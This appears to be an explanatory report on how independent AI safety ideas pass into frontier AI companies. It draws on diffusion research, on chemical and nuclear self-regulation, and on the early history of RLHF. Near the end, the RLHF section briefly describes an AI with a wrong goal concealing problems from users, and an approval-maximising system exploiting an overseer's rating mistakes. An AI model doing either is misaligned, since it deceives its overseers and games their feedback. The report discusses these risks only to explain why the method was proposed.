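# How safety ideas travel from independent researchers into commercial AI development

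## What it means for a company to adopt an outside safety idea

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or unintended behaviour. Much of it takes place outside the frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders have proposed training methods, tests for dangerous abilities, product features, company rules and limits on development itself. They can rarely implement these proposals alone, because the companies own the models and decide when to release them. Companies have made some of the proposals ordinary commercial practice, adopted others in altered form and refused the rest.

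Since the 1940s, researchers have studied why some ideas get adopted, asking why farmers took up a new seed, why hospitals copied one another's management methods and why organisations publish rules that their staff do not follow. The general term for their subject is diffusion, the spread of a new idea or practice through a group over time. Little of this research concerns AI companies, and a few rival firms differ in obvious ways from thousands of farms, but it distinguishes causes that are easy to confuse.

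### Independent researchers and their ties to industry

Independent researchers work on AI safety outside the frontier developers, at universities, at nonprofits or alone. Universities have played a smaller part than one might expect. According to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics until recently dismissed research on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) as a fringe concern. Cost has also limited their involvement, since training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research can work faster than universities and face fewer commercial constraints than companies.

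These researchers also need to publish quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months, by which time the leading models may have changed. Researchers therefore post papers on arXiv, a server for work that has not yet passed peer review. Many findings appear first, or only, on LessWrong, a discussion forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Readers there respond quickly and in detail, but people outside the community tend not to take the forums seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some established academics think LessWrong's contributors are far more confident than their knowledge justifies. Staff at frontier developers often know the researchers personally, so they may take an idea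 seriously long before academics do.

American federal science agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, and most organisations in the field depend on private donors. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks causes by how much good a donation can do. Perhaps the most prominent is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which by Transformer's count has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups concerned with transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays for much of the training of new researchers.

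The line between outside and inside is blurred. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier developers. Companies also pay outsiders directly. Anthropic runs a fellowship that gives researchers a stipend and a mentor on its staff, and OpenAI has paid outside experts to probe its models before release. Friendships, marriages and shared offices in the San Francisco Bay Area also connect the two groups.

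Such ties help ideas travel, since a researcher who can message a friend at a company doesn't need a formal channel. They also make it harder to tell where an idea began. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings) to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. If he is right, some research that seems to reach a company from outside started with the company's own preferences.

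### Adoption on paper and in practice

A company adopts a safety idea on paper when it announces, signs or publishes a practice. It adopts the idea in practice when the practice changes how it builds, tests or releases models. A press release, a signed pledge, a new team with "safety" in its name or a frontier safety policy (a company's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards) is enough to show adoption on paper. Showing adoption in practice requires evidence that the work has changed, such as a technical report that describes a new training step and measures its effect, a test that outsiders can repeat on the released model, a budget, or testimony from the staff who do the work. The most persuasive evidence is a decision that involved a sacrifice by the company, such as delaying a launch or withdrawing a feature because of a test result.

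A company may endorse an outside safety idea without using it, or use one for years without announcing it. Much of what frontier developers do is secret, so a lack of evidence that a company uses a method is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A company may also arrive at an idea by itself, so crediting an outsider requires a traceable route, such as a citation, a joint paper, a hire or a dated exchange.

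*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation of why an organisation may formally adopt an idea without putting it into practice. Meyer and Rowan argued that many formal structures, such as offices, programmes and written policies, exist because law, public opinion and the professions expect a proper organisation to have them. Earlier sociologists had mostly assumed that such structures exist because they help to coordinate work. On Meyer and Rowan's account, an organisation that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work. Using an accepted technique also shows responsibility and helps to protect the organisation against charges of negligence.

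When the expected structure conflicts with efficiency, an organisation would slow its work by enforcing the structure strictly and lose support by dropping it. Meyer and Rowan described a solution, decoupling, in which the organisation keeps both the structure and its efficiency by allowing a lasting gap between what it adopts on paper and what it does in practice. Managers rely on confidence and good faith instead of close inspection. Decoupling does not require bad faith, since a manager can sincerely believe in a policy and never be present when engineers set it aside.

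Even when a company puts a policy into practice, it may not get the intended results. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who described organisations that faithfully carry out policies only loosely connected to their purpose. Bromley and Powell expected this mostly where outcomes are hard to measure. AI safety fits that condition well, since a catastrophe that did not happen leaves no record. A developer could run every test an outside researcher proposed without making its model any safer.

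### What makes an idea easy to take up

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the rural sociologist Everett Rogers drew on more than 500 studies to identify five attributes that potential adopters weigh. Relative advantage is how much better the new thing is than what it replaces. A training method that reduces harmful answers and also makes a chatbot more helpful has an obvious advantage for a company that sells chatbots. Compatibility is how well the new practice fits the adopter's existing systems, skills and aims. A filter that screens a model's finished answers is more compatible than a safeguard that needs a new model design, because the filter can be added to an existing product.

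Complexity makes an idea less likely to be adopted. An engineer can grasp a fixed list of test questions in an afternoon, but may need months to follow a mathematical theory of how an advanced agent would reason. Trialability is how easily a company can try an idea on a small scale. A company can run a new misuse detector on one per cent of its traffic for a week, but a week-long pause in training would teach it little about the effects of a two-year pause. Observability is how easily others can see the practice and its benefits. Every rival can see a published test score, but would see little sign that a company had improved its protection against model theft.

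Two older studies show how much trialability and compatibility can matter. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, who studied hybrid corn in Iowa, found that adoption took more than ten years and that most farmers at first planted only a fraction of their fields with the new seed. Being able to try it on a small scale let them reduce their risk. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinos, a two-year campaign to persuade residents to boil their drinking water largely failed. Boiling water was simple and cheap, but residents associated boiled water with illness, and healthy people did not want to drink it.

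The Peruvian case concerns compatibility with beliefs rather than equipment. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) divide the fit between a practice and its adopter into technical, cultural and political. Political fit concerns interests and power. A rule that lets a safety team block a launch may be technically trivial, needing only a line in a release checklist, and still fail because it takes authority away from the people who run the product.

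An adopter must also be able to understand what outsiders offer. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new external information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows. Research staff therefore both produce findings and enable the firm to use those of others. A company that lets its expertise in a field lapse may later fail to see that an outside result matters. On this account, a frontier developer that hires independent safety researchers also gains people who can judge later outside papers. But the definition includes commercial application, and a firm may understand a safety proposal well yet find no commercial use for it.

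### How adoption spreads between companies

Rogers's attributes describe a single adopter's decision. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed an equation for the group:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

N is the number of adopters so far, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which new adopters appear. The constant m is the number that will eventually adopt, so m − N is the number that have yet to do so. Each of these adopts at the rate p + qN/m. The first term, p, covers adoption that does not depend on what others have done. The coefficient q measures imitation, and its effect grows with N/m, the share that has already adopted.

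Suppose there are two groups of 100 companies, and every company will eventually adopt some practice. Companies in group A decide independently, with p = 0.2 and q = 0. Those in group B mostly copy each other, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.6. If we approximate the equation in one-year steps, group A gains 0.2 × 100 = 20 adopters in the first year and 0.2 × 80 = 16 in the second. Group B gains 0.02 × 100 = 2 in the first year and (0.02 + 0.6 × 2/100) × 98, or about 3.1, in the second.

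| Year | A: new adopters | A: total | B: new adopters | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 48.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 27.3 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 79.0 | 15.7 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 89.3 | 8.1 | 92.7 |

Adoption in group A starts fast and slows from the second year, because fewer companies are left to adopt the idea. Adoption in group B follows an S-shaped curve. It stays low for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off, so an observer in year three might well conclude that the idea had failed. The adoption rate peaks at N = m(q − p)/2q, where the derivative of the right-hand side is zero, which is about 48 companies here.

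The model has to be used carefully when m is small. With six frontier developers instead of 100 companies, and the same p and q, a single adopter raises the yearly adoption rate for each of the others from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.6/6 = 0.12, a sixfold increase. One company's choice can then decide the outcome, and a smooth adoption curve is no longer meaningful. The equation also treats adoption as a yes-or-no event, so it does not distinguish a signed pledge from a changed training run, and it does not explain why companies imitate each other.

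*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted in 2000) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from law, government and others an organisation depends on. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who trained in the same places bring the same idea of good practice to every employer. Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty, when an organisation that does not know what to do copies one that seems to. None of the three requires the adopted practice to work, so organisations can become more similar without becoming more effective.

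Legal requirements, copying and shared professional norms are all plausible pressures on frontier developers. Safety researchers carry their norms with them when they move between companies, and uncertainty about which safeguards an unusually capable model needs encourages companies to copy each other. These pressures should affect the timing of adoption differently. A law that binds every company from the same date should produce a sudden jump, while copying should produce a gradual build-up after a visible first adopter.

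The best-known test of how timing affects adoption is *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997), which combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals. The researchers studied total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance that had spread widely among American organisations. They examined when hospitals adopted it, how closely each programme followed the standard pattern, and what happened afterwards to efficiency and legitimacy.

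AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, a reader's summary of the study, lists three hypotheses. The first is that late adopters conform more closely than early ones to the pattern others had established. The second is that ties to other adopting hospitals strengthen this tendency among late adopters and weaken it among early ones, since the same contacts can pass on either practical lessons or a template to copy. The third is that conformity brings more legitimacy and less efficiency. The results supported this account. Early adopters customised the methods and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard form and gained legitimacy.

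In *The Sequence of Isomorphism*, Seyfried, Döring and Ansmann found the same difference in motives in two surveys on quality management, one in higher education and one in the health sector. Early adopters were more likely to be trying to solve a problem, while late adopters were more likely to be responding to outside expectations.

This research gives a reason to think that AI companies don't always weaken an outside safety idea when they change it. The hospitals that changed the programme most were the ones that got practical use from it, while faithful copies could be largely for show. However, the early adopters may have been better-run hospitals that would have gained from almost any reform, and a pattern across thousands of hospitals is weak evidence about any single company.

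### Why an idea needs a supporter inside the firm

An outside proposal has to pass through product managers, engineers, lawyers and executives with different goals, although this report has so far treated a company as a single decision-maker. Two interview studies examined the work of people whose job was to get such proposals adopted. Both concern "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency and harmful content more than catastrophic risk, but the organisational problem is much the same.

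Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of responsible AI programmes at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops in 2022. They approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals from eight companies between February and July 2023. Half of them worked at social media companies and half at firms that sell to other businesses.

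Open hostility was rare in both studies. Interviewees in the first described product teams as agreeable, and some said people wanted to help, but the interviewees lacked authority. Product managers controlled time and money, and executives set launch dates, so a recommendation that threatened a date tended to be overruled. One participant in the second study, brought in before a major launch, recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company already had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, so the remark is a fairly clear example of decoupling.

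Performance measures made this work harder because companies rewarded staff for revenue, users and engagement, and ethics workers struggled to express an avoided harm in comparable terms. Ali and colleagues also found that frequent reorganisations broke the personal relationships the work relied on; one intern had three managers in three months. The researchers asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether they knew of a responsible AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team.

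Ahlawat and colleagues report that ethics staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't disrupt anyone's plans, but fixing it may mean dropping a feature or delaying work by a month. One team built a fairness metric into the system its company used to compare product versions, but found it harder to get people to act on it. If the same holds at frontier developers, outside tests would probably spread more easily than outside limits.

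Staff who did change products generally used one of three approaches. Some presented the problem as a matter of product quality. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams build a better product. Others acted during a public crisis, when executives briefly gave them more power. The most effective approach was to point to a law. A participant in the second study said that if one lawyer said regulation required something, that would override any amount of executive disagreement. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because concerns that fit none of these approaches rarely led to changes.

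Senior backing mattered throughout. Some teams that had it turned an optional review into a compulsory step before release. Where it was missing, individuals carried the risk of speaking up, and layoffs could remove a whole programme. The evidence is one-sided, since it comes mainly from ethics staff and hardly at all from the managers who overruled them. It also predates much of the growth of safety teams at frontier developers. Even so, the ethics staff were employees with access to the product and a mandate to improve it. An independent researcher has neither, and so depends on someone inside the company who will use their time and influence to promote the idea.

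### Four factors to test

Four factors stand out from this research as possible explanations of any particular case.

An idea has credibility when people in the company believe the proposer and the evidence. Credibility can come from a published result that the company's engineers can repeat, from reputation, or from personal acquaintance, but the company also needs enough expertise to judge the work. One test of whether credibility mattered is whether decision-makers changed their minds when the evidence arrived or had already wanted the idea.

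Compatibility depends on how well a safety idea fits a company's technology, culture, politics and business model. Companies are more likely to adopt an idea that also improves the product than one that only makes it safer. When a company changes a proposal, the parts it changes are often those that fit poorly.

Regulation here includes both laws in force and the expectation of future ones. In the interviews, it was the strongest influence on whether companies adopted safety ideas, but it does not guarantee adoption in practice. Ahlawat and colleagues cite Ari Waldman's work on privacy law, in which vague, procedural rules let companies' own lawyers define compliance, and regulators and courts came to accept the existence of a procedure as a sign that a company had complied.

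Peer pressure is the influence of rivals and the profession, and combines what DiMaggio and Powell call mimetic and normative pressures. It can spread a safeguard quickly among a few companies that watch one another closely. It can also discourage adoption if the first company to adopt a safeguard takes on a burden that its rivals avoid. A voluntary programme may attract weak performers that mainly want the good reputation, a problem known as adverse selection. Dates help to separate peer pressure from regulation, but only roughly, because companies often copy one another when they expect a law.

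## Voluntary safety programmes in the chemical and nuclear industries

American chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators dealt with adverse selection and peer pressure decades before AI companies did. In each industry, a single accident damaged every firm's reputation, and the firms responded with a voluntary safety programme. The nuclear programme is widely regarded as a success, but members of the chemical programme reduced their pollution no faster than firms outside it.

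### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the chemical industry was already falling, and the share of people with a favourable view of it dropped from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the failings of careless ones. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes have appeared only in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

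The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the programme in October 1989. The association then required all members to participate. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The practices specified what a firm should set up, but not what it should achieve. For instance, the pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying an amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper.

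Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to check the report. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

Many economists would expect such a programme to suffer from adverse selection and from moral hazard, in which firms join and then skip the expensive work because nobody is watching. Other scholars thought that embarrassment in front of colleagues, shared norms and the exchange of practical advice could change behaviour without penalties. King and Lenox tested the two views against each other in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

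They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme took effect. Responsible Care had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

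Because some chemicals are far more toxic than others, King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals using the official threshold for reporting an accidental spill. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A firm's score was the average of its facilities' scores, with larger facilities counting for more.

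Members were larger than non-members, more focused on chemicals and better known (the researchers measured fame by asking business students which company names they recognised). They also polluted more than other firms of their size and sector, and they worked in dirtier sectors. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but so would a sincere wish to improve among the most polluting firms. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

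The results on improvement were clearer. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and in their simpler models members improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

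Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, firms outside Responsible Care improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old rate. Without this comparison, any member could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that the programme worked. One possible reason for the difference is that the programme shifted outside pressure on to firms that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

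Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study covering a longer period. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for firms' choice of whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year.

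The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A plausible explanation is that firms had a reason to take the programme's advice on accidents even if nobody checked, because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

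### What outside certification changed

The association first attempted checks in 1996, using reviewers from other chemical companies. These reviews were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test of the programme by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, two years after the peer reviews began, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

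The association approved a stricter system in June 2002. From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor, first by the end of 2007 and then every three years. Outside research may have contributed to the change. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise. The industry's public response in 2002 was more defensive. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme named Yosie cited its new management system and its recognition at a world summit in Johannesburg. Such recognition supports the programme's legitimacy but is poor evidence that emissions fell.

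Certification seems to have made little difference. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) used the same approach on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit.

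It probably matters that the auditors certified a firm's management practices, so a firm with orderly procedures could pass even if its emissions hadn't changed. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest another reason for the result on accidents, that every facility already had an interest in preventing them. An independent auditor adds little if the standard is easy to meet or if firms would have met it anyway.

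### Why peer review had force in the nuclear industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident criticised both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and urged operators to set and police their own standards. That December the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the main study of how INPO worked, and Rees judged the institute a surprising success.

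Each nuclear utility had a selfish reason to care how well the others ran their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC temporarily closed other reactors of the same design, although their owners had done nothing wrong. Utilities expected that another serious accident could turn the public and Congress against nuclear power. Federal law also requires all operators to contribute if the damages from one accident exceed the plant's liability insurance.

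INPO acts on this concern by inspecting plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant watching people work and then rate the plant. Someone who runs a control room elsewhere is hard to mislead with well-written procedures. The visiting staff also take useful practices back to their own plants.

At a yearly private meeting, INPO's president then showed the chief executives how every plant had scored, so those with poor scores were exposed in front of their peers. A chief executive can order repairs, replace a plant manager and find the money, none of which the AI ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues could do. INPO kept its reports from the public and relied instead on exposure to a small, knowledgeable audience with power over the plants.

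Poor ratings could also cost a utility money, which gave executives a reason to improve even if they didn't mind embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered the ratings when setting premiums.

The NRC's power to close plants backed up the industry's peer pressure. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to reveal its own assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. They borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, one of the worst performers, illustrates why peer pressure needed a regulator behind it. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter,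 and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988.

Rees's evidence is weaker in one respect than the evidence on chemicals, because every nuclear utility joined INPO and there were no non-members for comparison. Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, but the NRC also tightened its own rules in those years, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to INPO. Conditions were also unusually favourable for sharing safety practices. There were only a few dozen operators, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost little by teaching another how to run a safer plant. There are even fewer frontier developers, but they compete directly for customers and staff.

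### Paying for a shared reputation

Nuclear operators wanted every competitor inside the programme, but other voluntary programmes work by separating members from non-members. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), explain these programmes using the economic theory of clubs. A club good is something that many members can enjoy at once but that the club can withhold from outsiders, and in these programmes it is a reputation. Members bear the expense of following the club's rules, and in return they may use its name. Customers, neighbours and regulators can learn something from the name that they could not easily find out for themselves. If the name is valuable enough, firms will do more for the environment than they would alone.

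In this theory, a firm first chooses whether to join, and then whether to follow the rules or shirk (Prakash and Potoski, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, 2006). Suppose that membership is worth $1 million to a firm, that following the rules costs $200,000, and that a firm caught shirking loses the whole benefit. Shirking saves $200,000 and risks $1 million, so it pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent. Without monitoring, the firms most eager to join may be those that intend to shirk, because they get the reputation almost free. A club can also become too large, since membership no longer distinguishes a firm if every firm belongs.

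Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, write and carry out a plan, assign responsibilities and set up a way to correct problems. Certification initially costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and the facility must renew it through annual audits. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not require better environmental results, and Potoski and Prakash found no clear mechanism for punishing members who break the rules. Unlike the early Responsible Care programme, it relies heavily on outside auditors.

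Potoski and Prakash's sample contained 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. Facilities that inspectors visited more often were more likely to join, as were those with a middling compliance record. Facilities that had always complied with the law and those that never had were the least likely to join. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent violating clean-air rules by about 25 days a year, or 7 per cent of the year. In a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

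The estimate of 25 days depends heavily on a statistical correction, which models what the certified facilities would have done without the standard. The article gives average times in breach of 11.4 per cent for certified facilities and 12.5 per cent for the rest, a gap of about four days a year. Other researchers have had mixed results. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists several studies that found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. The evidence for ISO 14001 is better than that for Responsible Care, but it does not establish that audits of management systems reliably work.

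### The threat of regulation

Fear of a law can motivate firms even when their customers care little about a programme's name. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this as a contest in which firms first decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a law. Firms can prevent the law by reducing pollution just enough that citizens no longer find the campaign worthwhile.

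A simplified version shows how much is enough. Suppose that a campaign would produce a law requiring a pollution cut of m units, that citizens value each unit at b, and that the campaign would cost them F. If firms have already cut v units, the law would add only m − v, so citizens campaign when b(m − v) is greater than F. The smallest voluntary cut that prevents the campaign is therefore

v = m − F/b

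Suppose a law would require firms to cut 10 units (m), each unit cut is worth 3 to citizens (b), and campaigning for the law would cost citizens 12 (F). Firms then need to cut 6 units voluntarily to avoid the law. If organising becomes harder and F rises to 24, a cut of 2 units is enough, and at 30 firms need do nothing. The voluntary standard is always weaker than the law it replaces, but citizens are no worse off. In the first case, the 6 units are worth 18 to them, which equals the 30 they would gain from the law minus the 12 the campaign would cost. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides in this way.

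Between 1988 and 1992, toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups. Membership served as a measure of the threat of regulation. The pattern fits the model, although these states may differ in other ways.

The model assumes that citizens can see how much firms have really cut. If they can't, a convincing announcement may stop the campaign as effectively as a real reduction and cost firms much less. A threat of regulation can then lead firms to adopt a programme formally but change little.

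In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act kept such promises between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to honour a commitment to regulate themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when the commitment had been made without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties.

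Their finding about explicit threats can be reconciled with that of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett if the general prospect of regulation gives firms a reason to act, while a direct threat against a particular firm mainly gets it to sign up. Inspecting firms closely helps in both cases because it makes empty promises easier to detect.

The date a firm joins also helps predict whether it will change its behaviour. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, a voluntary agreement of the 1990s between American electric utilities and the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. Participants as a whole reduced their emissions no more than other utilities did. Early joiners reduced theirs more, but late joiners, who cooperated largely for show, offset this in the average. The early joiners had faced more political pressure in their states and had closer ties to the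 industry's trade association. Hospitals that adopted total quality management showed a similar split between early and late adopters. In a voluntary agreement the split is also unfair, since latecomers share a reputation that others earned.

### Conditions to check at AI companies

Taken together, these studies predict that a company will put a voluntary commitment into practice under the following conditions.

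| Condition | Main evidence | What to look for at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Competent outsiders inspect the work | Rees; Potoski and Prakash | Evaluators with enough access and skill to find a failure the company has missed |
| Inspection covers results as well as procedures | Vidovic and colleagues | Measurements of how well safeguards perform, beyond confirmation that a policy exists |
| Bad findings reach people with power | Rees | Evidence that the chief executive, board, insurer or regulator saw them |
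| Failure has a price | King and Lenox | A delayed release, a lost contract, a higher premium or an expulsion |
| A regulator watches the whole industry | Short and Toffel | Legal powers to inspect, and signs that officials use them |
| The company joined early and without a direct threat | Delmas and Montes-Sancho; Short and Toffel | The date of the commitment and what the government was demanding at the time |

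No programme met all of these conditions, and the studies do not show how many are necessary. The last condition is more a sign of a firm's motives than a cause of good behaviour. Companies are also likely to comply more readily when they would bear the harm themselves, as chemical firms did with accidents. An AI developer has a strong commercial reason to stop thieves from copying its model, and a weaker one to prevent damage that would mostly affect people who are not its customers.

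A serious objection to applying this research to AI is that catastrophic risk, unlike emissions, mostly cannot be measured. Federal law required thousands of factories to report what they released, which allowed King and Lenox to show that Responsible Care was not working. They noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Even in the chemical industry, they did not judge firms by their accidents, which were too rare to reveal much about performance. Similarly, an AI developer that has never caused a catastrophe may have excellent safeguards or may have been lucky.

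The nuclear industry had the same difficulty, since meltdowns are far too rare to count, and it partly addressed this by tracking warning signs such as unplanned shutdowns. AI companies and their evaluators can likewise record how often people get past a model's safeguards, or whether a model can help with a dangerous task. Reactor engineers understand fairly well how a failed valve or a confused operator can lead to a meltdown, but nobody has observed the sequence from a worrying test result to an AI catastrophe, so deciding how much each warning sign matters is partly a matter of judgement. Outsiders can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and delayed a release when a model failed them, but it is much harder to establish whether those were the right tests.

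## Learning from human feedback, a safety proposal that became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, so nobody has to define good behaviour in advance. Like the chemical and nuclear programmes, it began as a safety proposal. Those programmes asked firms to accept costs that few customers would notice, but RLHF improved the product, and frontier developers adopted it within a few years.

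### From university research to OpenAI

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In a game, the score can be the reward. For a task such as cleaning a table, an engineer has to write a formula for success, and the program may satisfy the formula without cleaning the table properly. From about 2011, academics including Riad Akrour, Michèle Sebag and Aaron Wilson studied how a program could learn the reward from people's comparisons of its behavior. Their test problems were small, and Wilson's experiments used simulated people.

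Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave the idea a safety purpose in a series of online essays. *Approval directed agents*, hosted by Arbital, describes an agent that predicts how a human overseer would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano wanted an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, since a system with a slightly wrong goal might conceal problems from its users. An agent guided by approval should fail more gently, because if the overseer rated carelessly, the agent would behave carelessly and someone would probably notice. Christiano also recognised that a system built simply to maximise approval might seek out actions that the overseer rated highly by mistake.

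The practical obstacle was that collecting so many human ratings would be expensive. In *Efficient feedback*, also on Arbital, Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings, then using it to train a question-answering system. He also noted that comparing answers had an advantage over scoring them, since raters would have to keep adjusting their scores as the system improved. OpenAI's later method closely follows this outline.

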